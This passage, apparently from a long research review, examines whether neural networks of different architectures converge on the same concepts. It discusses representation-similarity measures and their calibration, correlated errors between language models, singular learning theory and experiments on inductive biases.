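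This control is the best part of the study, and comparisons between architectures need something like it. But a method that measures a gap of 0.19 between a network and itself may miss subtle differences between architectures. Mamba also has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the second Pythia, which may have inflated Mamba's score. And sparse autoencoders recover only some of a network's features, so if Mamba had a few concepts that Pythia lacked, the method could easily have missed them.

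Matched features with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple, responding to a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below about 0.2 had no evident meaning. The natural abstractions hypothesis is mainly about the complex features, for which the evidence is weaker. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so architecture is probably not the main reason.

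*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger agreement, with 99.98% of Mamba's features "aligned" with a transformer's, but this figure deserves little weight. The researchers scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. The best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and the researchers set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing that range. Even the best pair disagreed on more than half of the tokens that activated either feature.

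Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for chance, which could matter a great deal. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.38. The models also differed in size, with 130 million parameters for Mamba and 70 million for the transformer, and so did the autoencoders, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for the transformer. The difference in autoencoder size undermines their most interesting observation. One Mamba feature responded to timestamps, slashes in web addresses and several other unrelated things, while its closest match in the transformer responded only to timestamps in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size memory forces it to combine these things, but a smaller set of features would also have to combine more things in any architecture.

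### One algorithm, written one token late

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two designs carry out a particular computation. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a language model tends to predict "Curie". Researchers call the mechanism responsible an induction circuit. In a transformer, it consists mainly of two attention heads. The first adds information to each token about the one before it, so "Curie" carries a record of having followed "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, the second head uses that record to attend to "Curie" and raises the probability that it comes next.

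Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers traced the computation with a causal method called path patching. They ran the model on a text and on an altered version with a different surname, copied activations from one run into the other along one path at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. The largest effect came from the memory state in layer 17 of 24. A small convolution in that layer, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "Marie" with "Curie" and writes the pair into memory. The model retrieves the pair when "Marie" appears again.

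Both designs therefore store the surname under the first name and look it up later, but with different parts and at different positions. The transformer stores this record at "Curie" itself, while Mamba stores it at the following token. Wang and colleagues do not know why, since nothing in Mamba's design seems to require the delay. They saw the same delay in early work on a second task. The comparison is qualitative and covers one Mamba model. In practice, someone who knew the circuit from transformers and looked for it at the same token in Mamba would be looking one position too early.

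## Whether networks grow more alike as they grow more capable

Comparing one small transformer with one small Mamba model can't reveal a trend. If greater capability removes the differences that architecture causes, networks of different designs should become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that stronger networks are more alike, and three groups re-examined their measurement in 2026. The groups agree on many of the numbers but interpret them differently.

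### The original measurement

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks that differed in architecture, training objective and training data. They grouped the networks by how well each adapted to a standard set of visual tasks, then computed the average mutual k-nearest-neighbour score within each group. Networks that solved more of the tasks shared more neighbours, while the weak ones varied much more.

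This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether capability overrides architecture, but architecture, objective, data and size all varied at once. Huh and colleagues also remark that AI systems are becoming more homogeneous in architecture as well as in capability. If the best networks tend to have similar designs, that alone could make them more alike, even if capability removes no differences.

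Their better-known measurement compares vision networks with language models. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and computed the neighbour score, with ten neighbours, for every pair of layers, one from each network. They then kept the highest score.

They rated each language model by 1 minus its bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to encode one byte of text, so models that predict text better get higher ratings. Alignment with vision networks rose roughly linearly with this rating, and better vision networks also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, aligned best, but its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet labels alone. That fits the idea that a narrow task puts fewer constraints on a representation.

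### What unrelated networks score

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić asked how much of the rise in similarity scores would appear even if the networks had nothing in common. Larger networks are wider, with more numbers in each representation, and deeper, with more layers. Each property raises the scores by itself.

Width matters most for CKA and similar measures. Suppose two networks have $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons in the layers under comparison, and their activations on $n$ inputs are unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other averages zero, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$, because a finite sample always contains some accidental correlation. CKA adds up these squares over all pairs of neurons, for a total of

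$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

If two networks of width $d$ had purely random activations, their CKA score on $n$ inputs, after the usual rescaling, would be about $d/(n+d)$. This is close to $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,024 inputs, the score would be about 0.16 for two networks of width 192 and about 0.89 for two of width 8,192. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so chance usually inflates the score less than this, but widths in the study ranged from about 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs.

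For neighbour overlap, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 here, whatever the width.

Depth inflates similarity scores because researchers report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network have 384 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 384 scores produced by chance will be well above the average. In a simulation of two unrelated networks with random activations, the highest CKA score still rose with the number of layers.

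Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep every activation as it is but match each picture with a randomly chosen caption, using the same shuffle for all layers. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. A few hundred shuffles show what scores networks of this width and depth would get if the pairing carried no information. If $\tau$ is the level that only about 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

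$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score. An original score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while anything below the threshold becomes zero and a perfect 1 stays at 1.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

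Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and say that it refines the Platonic one without refuting it. If two networks have the same geometry, each input has the same neighbours in both, but the converse doesn't hold. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. Anyone who cites rising CKA scores as evidence of convergence now needs to show that the rise remains after this correction.

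### Links without lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA covers the whole set of inputs and depends on numerical similarities. Either change could explain the difference between their trends.

To separate the two, the researchers built a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. They rank all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and go down the list, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect it. After $n-1$ links, every input is connected to every other by some route. This network of links is a minimum spanning tree. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links for two networks, the score is

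$$\frac{\lvert T_X \cap T_Y \rvert}{n-1}.$$

Two unrelated trees would share about $2/n$ of their links, or 0.2% for 1,024 inputs. The calibrated tree score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

The researchers then required shared links to have similar lengths as well. They rescaled each network's distances to a common range and gave each shared link the weight

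$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_X - \log D_Y \rvert}{t}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two networks and $t$ sets the tolerance. With $t = 1$, a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight. With $t = 0.1$ it keeps 39%, and with $t = 0.01$ almost nothing. At these three settings, the tree score fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value, and a version of the neighbour score with the same weights fell at nearly the same rate.

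A stricter rule lowers the score of any imperfect match, so some fall is inevitable. The flattening of the upward trend with model size, which occurred for both measures, is more informative. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared video with text. They conclude that relations between inputs converge both locally and globally, while distances converge much less.

Their evidence on distances is better than their evidence on global structure. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so these links make up at least half of the tree. A measure based on the tree is therefore at least half local and will follow the neighbour score closely.

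It is also unclear how much the disagreement about distances matters for concepts, since by Roeder and colleagues' theorem, distances can differ even between models with identical predictions.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the gallery grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, which challenges both conclusions. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 pictures, so the overlap in the smaller gallery is not a very local measure. In the larger gallery, the overlap was still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred was shared.

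The drop matters because pairs of networks that worked in the same medium held up much better. On a gallery that grew to a million pictures, two language models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time, and two vision networks of different sizes agreed 35% to 45% of the time. Over the same range, agreement between the vision and language networks fell about fiftyfold by the same measure.

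Poor captions don't explain the drop either. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million of the pictures. Using these descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

The relation between capability and alignment also depends on how finely alignment is measured. When the measure compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours among a million pictures, stronger language models no longer aligned better with vision models. The original trend returned when it compared the nearest 1% instead.

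Newer models departed from this trend even in the original setting. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and fitted a line to those from the 2024 study. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than their own average did, and alignment seemed to have levelled off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued. They did not scale up vision and language together, so a limited vision network might have capped the scores, although alignment levelled off against all four sizes of vision network they tried.

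A test on ImageNet, where every picture has a category, measured what images and text do share. It used representational similarity analysis (RSA), here the rank correlation between two networks' pairwise distances between representations. Vision networks from different families scored about 0.82 with each other. Pairs of one vision and one language network scored only 51% to 58% as high as pairs of vision networks. Longer captions raised the score only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

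The agreement was mostly in a few strong directions. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each network, the correlation between vision and language was 0.75, but it fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. Each network used the weaker directions consistently, so they were not noise. The researchers conclude that vision and language share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

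### Where the three readings conflict

The most direct disagreement is about what counts as local structure. Gröger and colleagues count a picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 as local, and find that agreement on these neighbours survives calibration. Koepke and colleagues reply that this score measures broad categories, so the "local" agreement that survived and the "global" agreement that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap. The results from the larger gallery support Koepke and colleagues. Shuffling can remove accidental similarity, but 1,024 pictures are still too sparse to test fine detail. The spanning-tree result has the same problem because it comes from the same pictures.

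The studies also disagree about whether global structure converges. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that it does, while You and colleagues find convergence using a measure that counts links and ignores their lengths. Koepke and colleagues report that, on ImageNet with long captions, calibrated CKA between vision and language networks is 83% to 92% of its level among vision networks.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. Gröger and colleagues tested whether similarity rises with capability, and similarity can be high without rising. Their short Wikipedia captions also limited how much agreement they could find. CKA gives most of its weight to the strongest directions, where Koepke and colleagues found the agreement.

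It is less clear whether the trend continues. Both studies that found a robust trend used the same three families of language models, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, all from 2023 or earlier. The levelling-off appears in newer models. If it holds up, the claim that networks will keep growing more alike as they grow more capable has lost much of its best-known support.

The natural abstractions hypothesis does not require full convergence, and the agreement that remains is roughly at the level of everyday nouns. Networks working in the same medium would pose a more serious problem if they also disagreed about fine detail. The same-medium pairs that Koepke and colleagues tested mostly agreed, though many had the same basic architecture.

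### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling shows whether two networks are more alike than expected by chance, but not whether they learned to be alike. Networks with similar architectures might process the same text similarly before any training. Usama and Chang (2026) checked this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, recording the activations of 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

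These models were more alike with random, untrained weights than when trained. CKA averaged 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and the share of common neighbours was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Usama and Chang attribute the untrained models' similarity to their shared transformer design, including its residual connections and layer normalization, and argue that training drives networks apart from a common starting point.

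The CKA figures are uncalibrated, and the models were wide for a test with only 800 inputs. The neighbour scores are more convincing, because two unrelated networks would share only about 0.6% of each input's five nearest neighbours by chance. But the result may depend on which layers one compares, since the paper elsewhere reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers, well above the untrained average.

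Architecture may not be the whole explanation either. Random weights tend to preserve similarities already in the input, so two problems that share many words could lie close together in every untrained transformer. Training would then replace this shared arrangement, based on wording, with one that depends more on meaning, and could do so differently in different models.

A high similarity score between two transformers is poor evidence that they learned the same concepts, because untrained networks of the same design may also score highly. Researchers need to compare the two scores. Comparisons between pictures and captions are less exposed to this problem. A picture shares no words with its caption, so two untrained networks would be unlikely to represent them similarly.

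The finding also doesn't rule out convergence among trained networks, since training may first drive them apart and greater capability may then bring them closer together. Usama and Chang did not follow models through training, but they found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Neighbour overlap differed in the same direction. If networks converge because they find the correct model of the world, the opposite would be more likely.

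On mathematics the result was the opposite, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, whereas common-sense questions can be answered well in many ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits Fu and colleagues' experiments, where networks agreed most when the task allowed few solutions.

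### The same wrong answers

Another way to look for convergence is to compare mistakes. Two accurate models will usually agree because both are right, so their overall agreement says little. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score of the form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

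where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. (They use the probabilities the models give each option, not just their top choices.)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.28.

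Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two broad question sets, $\kappa$ rose with accuracy, so more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that alternative architectures such as Mamba might not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. This is one of the few hints here about designs other than the transformer, and it favours the view that capability or data matters more than architecture.

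Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

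On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues could also estimate the effect of architecture. Two models with the same base architecture agreed on their mistakes about 7.6 percentage points more often, after allowing for accuracy, developer and other characteristics. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points. Accurate models had correlated errors even when their architectures and developers differed. But the architectures compared were probably mostly families of transformer, and models in one family often start from the same pretrained weights.

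Shared mistakes are also weak evidence for a shared model of reality. Two models can agree on a right answer because it is true, but a shared wrong answer more likely comes from their training text, a shared bias, or an option designed to be tempting. Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. These would make up a larger share of the best models' mistakes, which could produce some of the trend even if models weren't converging on misconceptions.

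Models in recent work still often agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the models did not all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

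### Why the trend tests architecture only weakly

Most of these studies vary the size of the networks or the medium they work in, but not their architecture. The 204 pairs that You and colleagues used came from 17 vision networks and 12 language models, all of them transformers. Usama and Chang's models were all transformers too. A rise in similarity among such networks shows that differences due to size, data and medium may shrink, but it can't show that differences due to architecture do.

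Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text might agree partly because they share an architecture, and only a comparison with other designs can rule that out. Someone who thinks capability overrides architecture could reply that the difference between pictures and text is bigger than the difference between attention and recurrence, so if networks agree despite the first, the second should hardly matter. This would be persuasive if both differences affected networks in the same way, but they may not.

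Architecture still seems to matter in some settings. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested systems that learn to predict how a visual environment will change. It reports evidence of convergence, but also constraints associated with the models' architecture.

A direct test would train transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks on the same data at several sizes. At each size, researchers would measure how similar networks of different designs are to each other, and how similar networks of the same design are when trained from different random seeds. If capability removes architectural differences, the gap between these two similarities should shrink as the networks improve. Wang and colleagues found such a gap to be only 0.02 between Pythia and Mamba, but they measured it at a single small size.

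## Why more data may not settle a concept

Two architectures that favour different concepts at the start of training may still converge on the same concept as they see more evidence. Convergence depends less on the size of the dataset than on how often the two concepts imply different predictions for the examples in it.

### The price of a preference

Suppose two concepts give the same answer on every input except a fraction $q$ of them. The architecture favours the wrong concept by $b$ bits, so the odds start at $2^b$ to 1 in its favour. Each example on which the concepts disagree shifts the odds towards the right one by $l$ bits on average, while the other examples leave them unchanged. After $n$ examples, the total shift is about $nql$ bits. The right concept therefore takes the lead at roughly

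$$n \approx \frac{b}{q\,l}.$$

With hypothetical values of $b = 1000$ and $l = 10$, it takes 100 disagreeing examples to cancel the preference. If the concepts disagree on one input in a thousand ($q = 0.001$), the network needs about 100,000 examples. If they disagree on one in a million, it needs about 100 million, and if they never disagree, no amount of data will cancel the preference.

The value of $l$ depends on how accurate the answers are. If one answer in a thousand is wrong at random, each example on which two yes-or-no concepts disagree gives about 10 bits of evidence. If one in ten is wrong, it gives about 2.5 bits, so the network needs four times as much data. If the people labelling the data tend to make the mistakes that the wrong concept predicts, $l$ is negative and more data favours the wrong concept.

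*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) gives description lengths of 171 and 907 for two features in a GPT-2 model. If those figures are in bits, a value of several hundred bits for $b$ is realistic. But they compare two features in one network, and the challenge from architecture depends on how $b$ differs between networks. Suppose one architecture favours the wrong concept by 1,000 bits and another by 200. With $l = 10$, their concepts differ only between the 20th and 100th disagreeing examples. At $q = 0.001$, that is between 20,000 and 100,000 examples in total, a range that a large training run would pass quickly.

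A small $q$ also means that the wrong concept causes few errors during training. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a bound for Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs. On a deterministic string of bits, the predictor makes at most as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program that prints the string. A bad starting preference therefore causes a limited number of mistakes, however long the string. But the predictor can only correct those mistakes if it sees the cases that expose them. A network can finish training with a concept that fails on one in a million inputs, and then be deployed where such inputs are common.

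Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach the same kind of threshold by treating learning as data compression. Their ideal learner picks the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A simple model with poor predictions wins when $N$ is small. A more complex one wins once its savings on the data have paid for its longer description.

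They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to judge whether a digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark in the last column of pixels was a better clue, but using it meant memorising many patterns, which varied with the source of the picture. Neural networks changed which features they relied on much as the calculation predicted. More data moved them from colour to shape. Where the watermark was available, still more data could move them on to the watermark, which would fail on pictures from a new source. The "right" concept in the formula for $n$ is only the one that best predicts the training data, and it need not be the human one.

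The formula is not a theorem for neural networks in general. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists a very small case as an open problem. It simplifies an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, places the coin at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training episodes, and asks how likely a network is to learn "move right". The answer for linear policies depends on how the input is encoded and not on the random starting weights, but nobody knows the answer for networks of finite width, even with two hidden units.

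### Observers who come to agree

The classical result on the optimistic side dates from 1962, when the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two observers who see the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule, but start with different probabilities. They assumed only that neither observer gives probability zero to an event that the other thinks might happen. They proved that both observers can be certain of eventually agreeing, to within any margin, on the probability of every future event. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

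*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the assumption is essentially necessary. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, gives an example of agreement failing without it. One observer is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that the figure is 75%. No sequence of flips will change either observer's mind. An architecture can have a similar effect, since it in effect rules out any function that the network can't compute.

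Even when the theorem applies, agreement can be slow. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who initially expects about 11% heads and an optimist who expects 89%, using 80 coins whose biases were drawn from the sceptic's beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between their forecasts of the entire future was 0.49 after 500 flips and still 0.30 after 2,000. By then their probabilities for the next flip differed by only a third of a percentage point, and they had agreed for most practical purposes long before.

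The theorem does not cover situations that never appear in the data. Two observers of the fruit photographs may come to agree that no green apple will ever appear, and still disagree about what to call one. This is consistent with the theorem because their forecasts of the stream have merged. The problem can be worse when a learner chooses its own data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but generally not of actions it doesn't take. If it starts out convinced that any departure from a certain policy will bring zero reward forever, it will keep to that policy as long as the rewards it expects there stay well above zero, and so never collect the evidence that would correct its belief.

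The observers in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem end up agreeing about what they will observe, but the theorem doesn't cover their internal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell start from agreement about observations and ask when one agent's latent variables can be translated into another's.

### When the data cannot tell two solutions apart

When $q = 0$, the simple calculation implies that the preference stays at $b$ bits forever, but Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory implies that it can grow.

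The theory deals with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, as is true of neural networks. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that fit the data. The share of belief near a given solution depends on the free energy of that region, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region's weights, averaged over the learner's prior, assign to the data. The lower the free energy, the larger the share. Watanabe showed that for $n$ examples it is roughly

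$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $L$ is the solution's average loss per example, so $nL$ measures how badly it fits all the data. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the weights must be set. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved. If halving the permitted error halves the volume of acceptable weights, $\lambda$ is 1.

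The logarithm comes from the volume of weights that fit the data almost as well as the best ones. An error of $\varepsilon$ per example adds $n\varepsilon$ to the total loss over $n$ examples, so this volume includes only weights whose loss per example is within about $1/n$ of the lowest. It shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$, so its negative logarithm grows as $\lambda \log n$.

$\lambda$ can vary even in a network with only two weights, $u$ and $v$. If the loss is $u^2 + v^2$, only one setting has zero loss, the area of settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $u^2v^2$, every setting with either weight at zero has zero loss. Levine explains that the low-loss region is then a cross whose area shrinks only about as fast as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. In real networks, the freedom to change weights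 without changing the loss comes largely from the network's structure. For example, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values. Since architecture determines which weights compute the same function, it can affect which of two solutions has the smaller $\lambda$.

Now suppose solutions $A$ and $B$ fit the data equally well. The terms in $L$ cancel, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of $A$ grows as

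$$(\lambda_B - \lambda_A) \log n.$$

Suppose that, for the photographs in which every apple is both red and round, some network has a $\lambda$ of 50 for the colour rule and 70 for the roundness rule. The colour rule's advantage is $20 \log_2 n$ bits, or about 200 bits after a thousand photographs, 400 after a million and 600 after a billion. A second architecture with the two values reversed would favour the roundness rule by the same amount on the same photographs. By contrast, a preference built into the prior stays fixed, because the prior affects the free energy only through terms that do not grow with $n$ (*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, 2026).

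So more of the same data can strengthen a preference that depends on architecture, or it can strengthen agreement if both architectures give the same rule the smaller $\lambda$. The theory gives no general reason to expect either outcome. Testing on fresh data from the same source won't reveal a disagreement, because both rules pass the test.

Evidence from even rare disagreements between the concepts grows in proportion to $n$, so it eventually overtakes any multiple of $\log n$. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the term "critical sample size" for the point at which one solution replaces another as the preferred one. In the earlier illustration with $q$ at one in a million, adding a difference of 20 in $\lambda$ to the 1,000-bit preference raises the requirement from 100 million examples to about 154 million. The $\log n$ term is decisive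 only when the concepts never or almost never disagree in training.

### Does gradient training behave this way?

The free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning. As Levine writes, it is a central open question whether the formula also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may end at a solution with a larger $\lambda$ because it reaches that one sooner.

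Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis, not a theorem, but they provide some evidence for it. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training set left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was badly nested. A network could therefore score perfectly either by checking the nesting or just by counting, and $q$ was zero. Its answers on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned, since only a counting network would accept them.

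The researchers then added strings that were well nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so by the simple calculation they don't favor either rule. But adding them raised the estimated $\lambda$ of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution. All 100 networks trained on the new mixture learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 31% to 0.4%. Adding a different kind of string that both rules reject raised it to 50%.

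The formula $b/(ql)$ is therefore incomplete, because examples on which two concepts agree can still change which one a network learns. The experiment gave the theory mixed support, though. Wang and Murfet chose the second kind of string to make counting harder, but it lowered the estimated $\lambda$ of both solutions, especially nesting, so they got the effect they wanted for a reason they had not predicted.

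Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also found that a Bayesian account fits gradient training well, at least in small experiments. In one, a transformer saw sequences of balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns. It could memorise the urns or learn to estimate the contents of any urn from the balls drawn so far. A formula with three fitted parameters that weighed each strategy's loss against its complexity predicted the network's outputs almost perfectly throughout training. Networks trained on more urns came to use the general method. But when the number of urns was moderate, longer training on the same urns led networks from the general method back to memorising.

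### Which disagreements can training include?

A defender of the natural abstractions hypothesis can reply that developers also use broader data and harder tasks, both of which raise $q$. This is a strong reply, because raising $q$ from one in a million to one in a thousand does as much as collecting a thousand times more data. Marty and colleagues' analysis likewise implies that a network needs less data when the sources are more varied.

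More data helps most with concepts like "tree". A rival such as "tall green thing" soon fails on bare trees in winter, bonsai and green lampposts. Ordinary photographs and text contain plenty of these, correctly labelled, so nobody has to think of the rival in advance. The data may never contain a counterexample to contrived rivals, such as "tree, except on one day in 2050", but these probably take a long description in any realistic architecture, so a network is unlikely to learn them. The rivals that remain are simple for some architecture and disagree with the human concept only in cases that the training data seldom includes.

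Some cases that would distinguish a learned concept from ours are missing from the data because they have not happened yet. A concept of harm learned from past events may match ours on all of them but differ over a future technology. Broader data can help only if people can describe such cases in advance and agree about them.

In other cases, the inputs are available but the correct answers are not. "True" and "what a careful person would believe" differ only where careful people are mistaken, and in those cases the labels they write will match the second concept. More of these labels would make $l$ negative, and harder tasks judged by the same people might only produce more of them. Training can distinguish the two concepts where the answer comes from something other than human opinion, such as a proof checker, a running program or tomorrow's weather. It is much less clear what could provide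 such answers for questions of history or ethics.

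## What architectures choose when the data leave a choice

Researchers can directly observe which of two rules a network tends to learn by training it on examples that fit both, then testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) did this in *What they do when in doubt*, often with only one training example.

### Four puzzles for three architectures

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers on four such puzzles, each from 100 random seeds. In the first puzzle, the only training example has 40 copies of one symbol as input and 40 copies of another as output. Given 35 copies, a network that has learned to count will output 35, while one that has memorised the output will produce 40. In the second puzzle, the input has 20 copies and the output has 40, so the rule could be doubling, adding 20 or memorising.

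The third puzzle has four training strings of nine symbols, such as aaaabaaaa, and the right answer is always the middle symbol. A linear rule picks the fifth symbol from the left. A hierarchical rule strips matching pairs from the two ends until one symbol remains. For the seven-symbol string aaabaaa, the linear rule gives a and the hierarchical rule gives b.

In the fourth, each of 40 symbols has its own translation, and the word "thrice" before a symbol means the translation is repeated three times. "Thrice" appears in the training set with only some of the symbols. For the rest, a network can combine the symbol's translation with the meaning of "thrice" and output three copies, or ignore "thrice" and output the one copy it has memorised.

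To measure a preference, the researchers reveal further examples that follow one of the rules, a few at a time, and retrain the network after each step. The description length of the rule for that network is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the rule's answer for the new input $x_t$, and $p_{t-1}$ is the probability that the network gave this answer after training on everything before it. An answer with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The total is therefore low if the network already follows the rule or picks it up quickly. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. This is a practical version of the quantity $C_A(f)$, the complexity of a solution as measured for one architecture.

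The table gives each architecture's preferred rule, that rule's score in nats, and the next lowest score. The LSTMs and convolutional networks here both included an attention mechanism.

| Puzzle | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | Count (8, 121) | Memorise (under 2, over 592) | Memorise (under 12, over 113) |
| Add, multiply or memorise | Multiply (1, 30) | Memorise (0, over 318) | Memorise (under 4, over 38) |
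| Hierarchical or linear | Hierarchical (26, 57) | Linear (0, 203) | Hierarchical (5, 35) |
| Compose or memorise (36 examples of "thrice") | Compose (62, 71) | Compose (1, 50) | Memorise (6, 148) |

No two architectures made the same four choices. In the third row, a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same four strings rank two rules in opposite orders, which is the situation at issue in the challenge from architecture. The preferences also seem to depend on the design of the network rather than its size. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied settings such as the number of layers, a preference switched in only three of 136 cases.

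But the LSTMs' choices depended heavily on the length of the training string. With ten symbols instead of 40, they memorised instead of counting. In the second puzzle, 95% of LSTMs without attention learned to add when the string had ten symbols, and 94% learned to multiply when it had 20. The number of examples mattered too. With six examples of "thrice", every architecture preferred memorising. With 36, the convolutional networks and the LSTMs with attention had switched to composing, but the transformers had not. So even within one simple task, an architecture's ranking of rules can change with the data.

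### A third rule that nobody had tested

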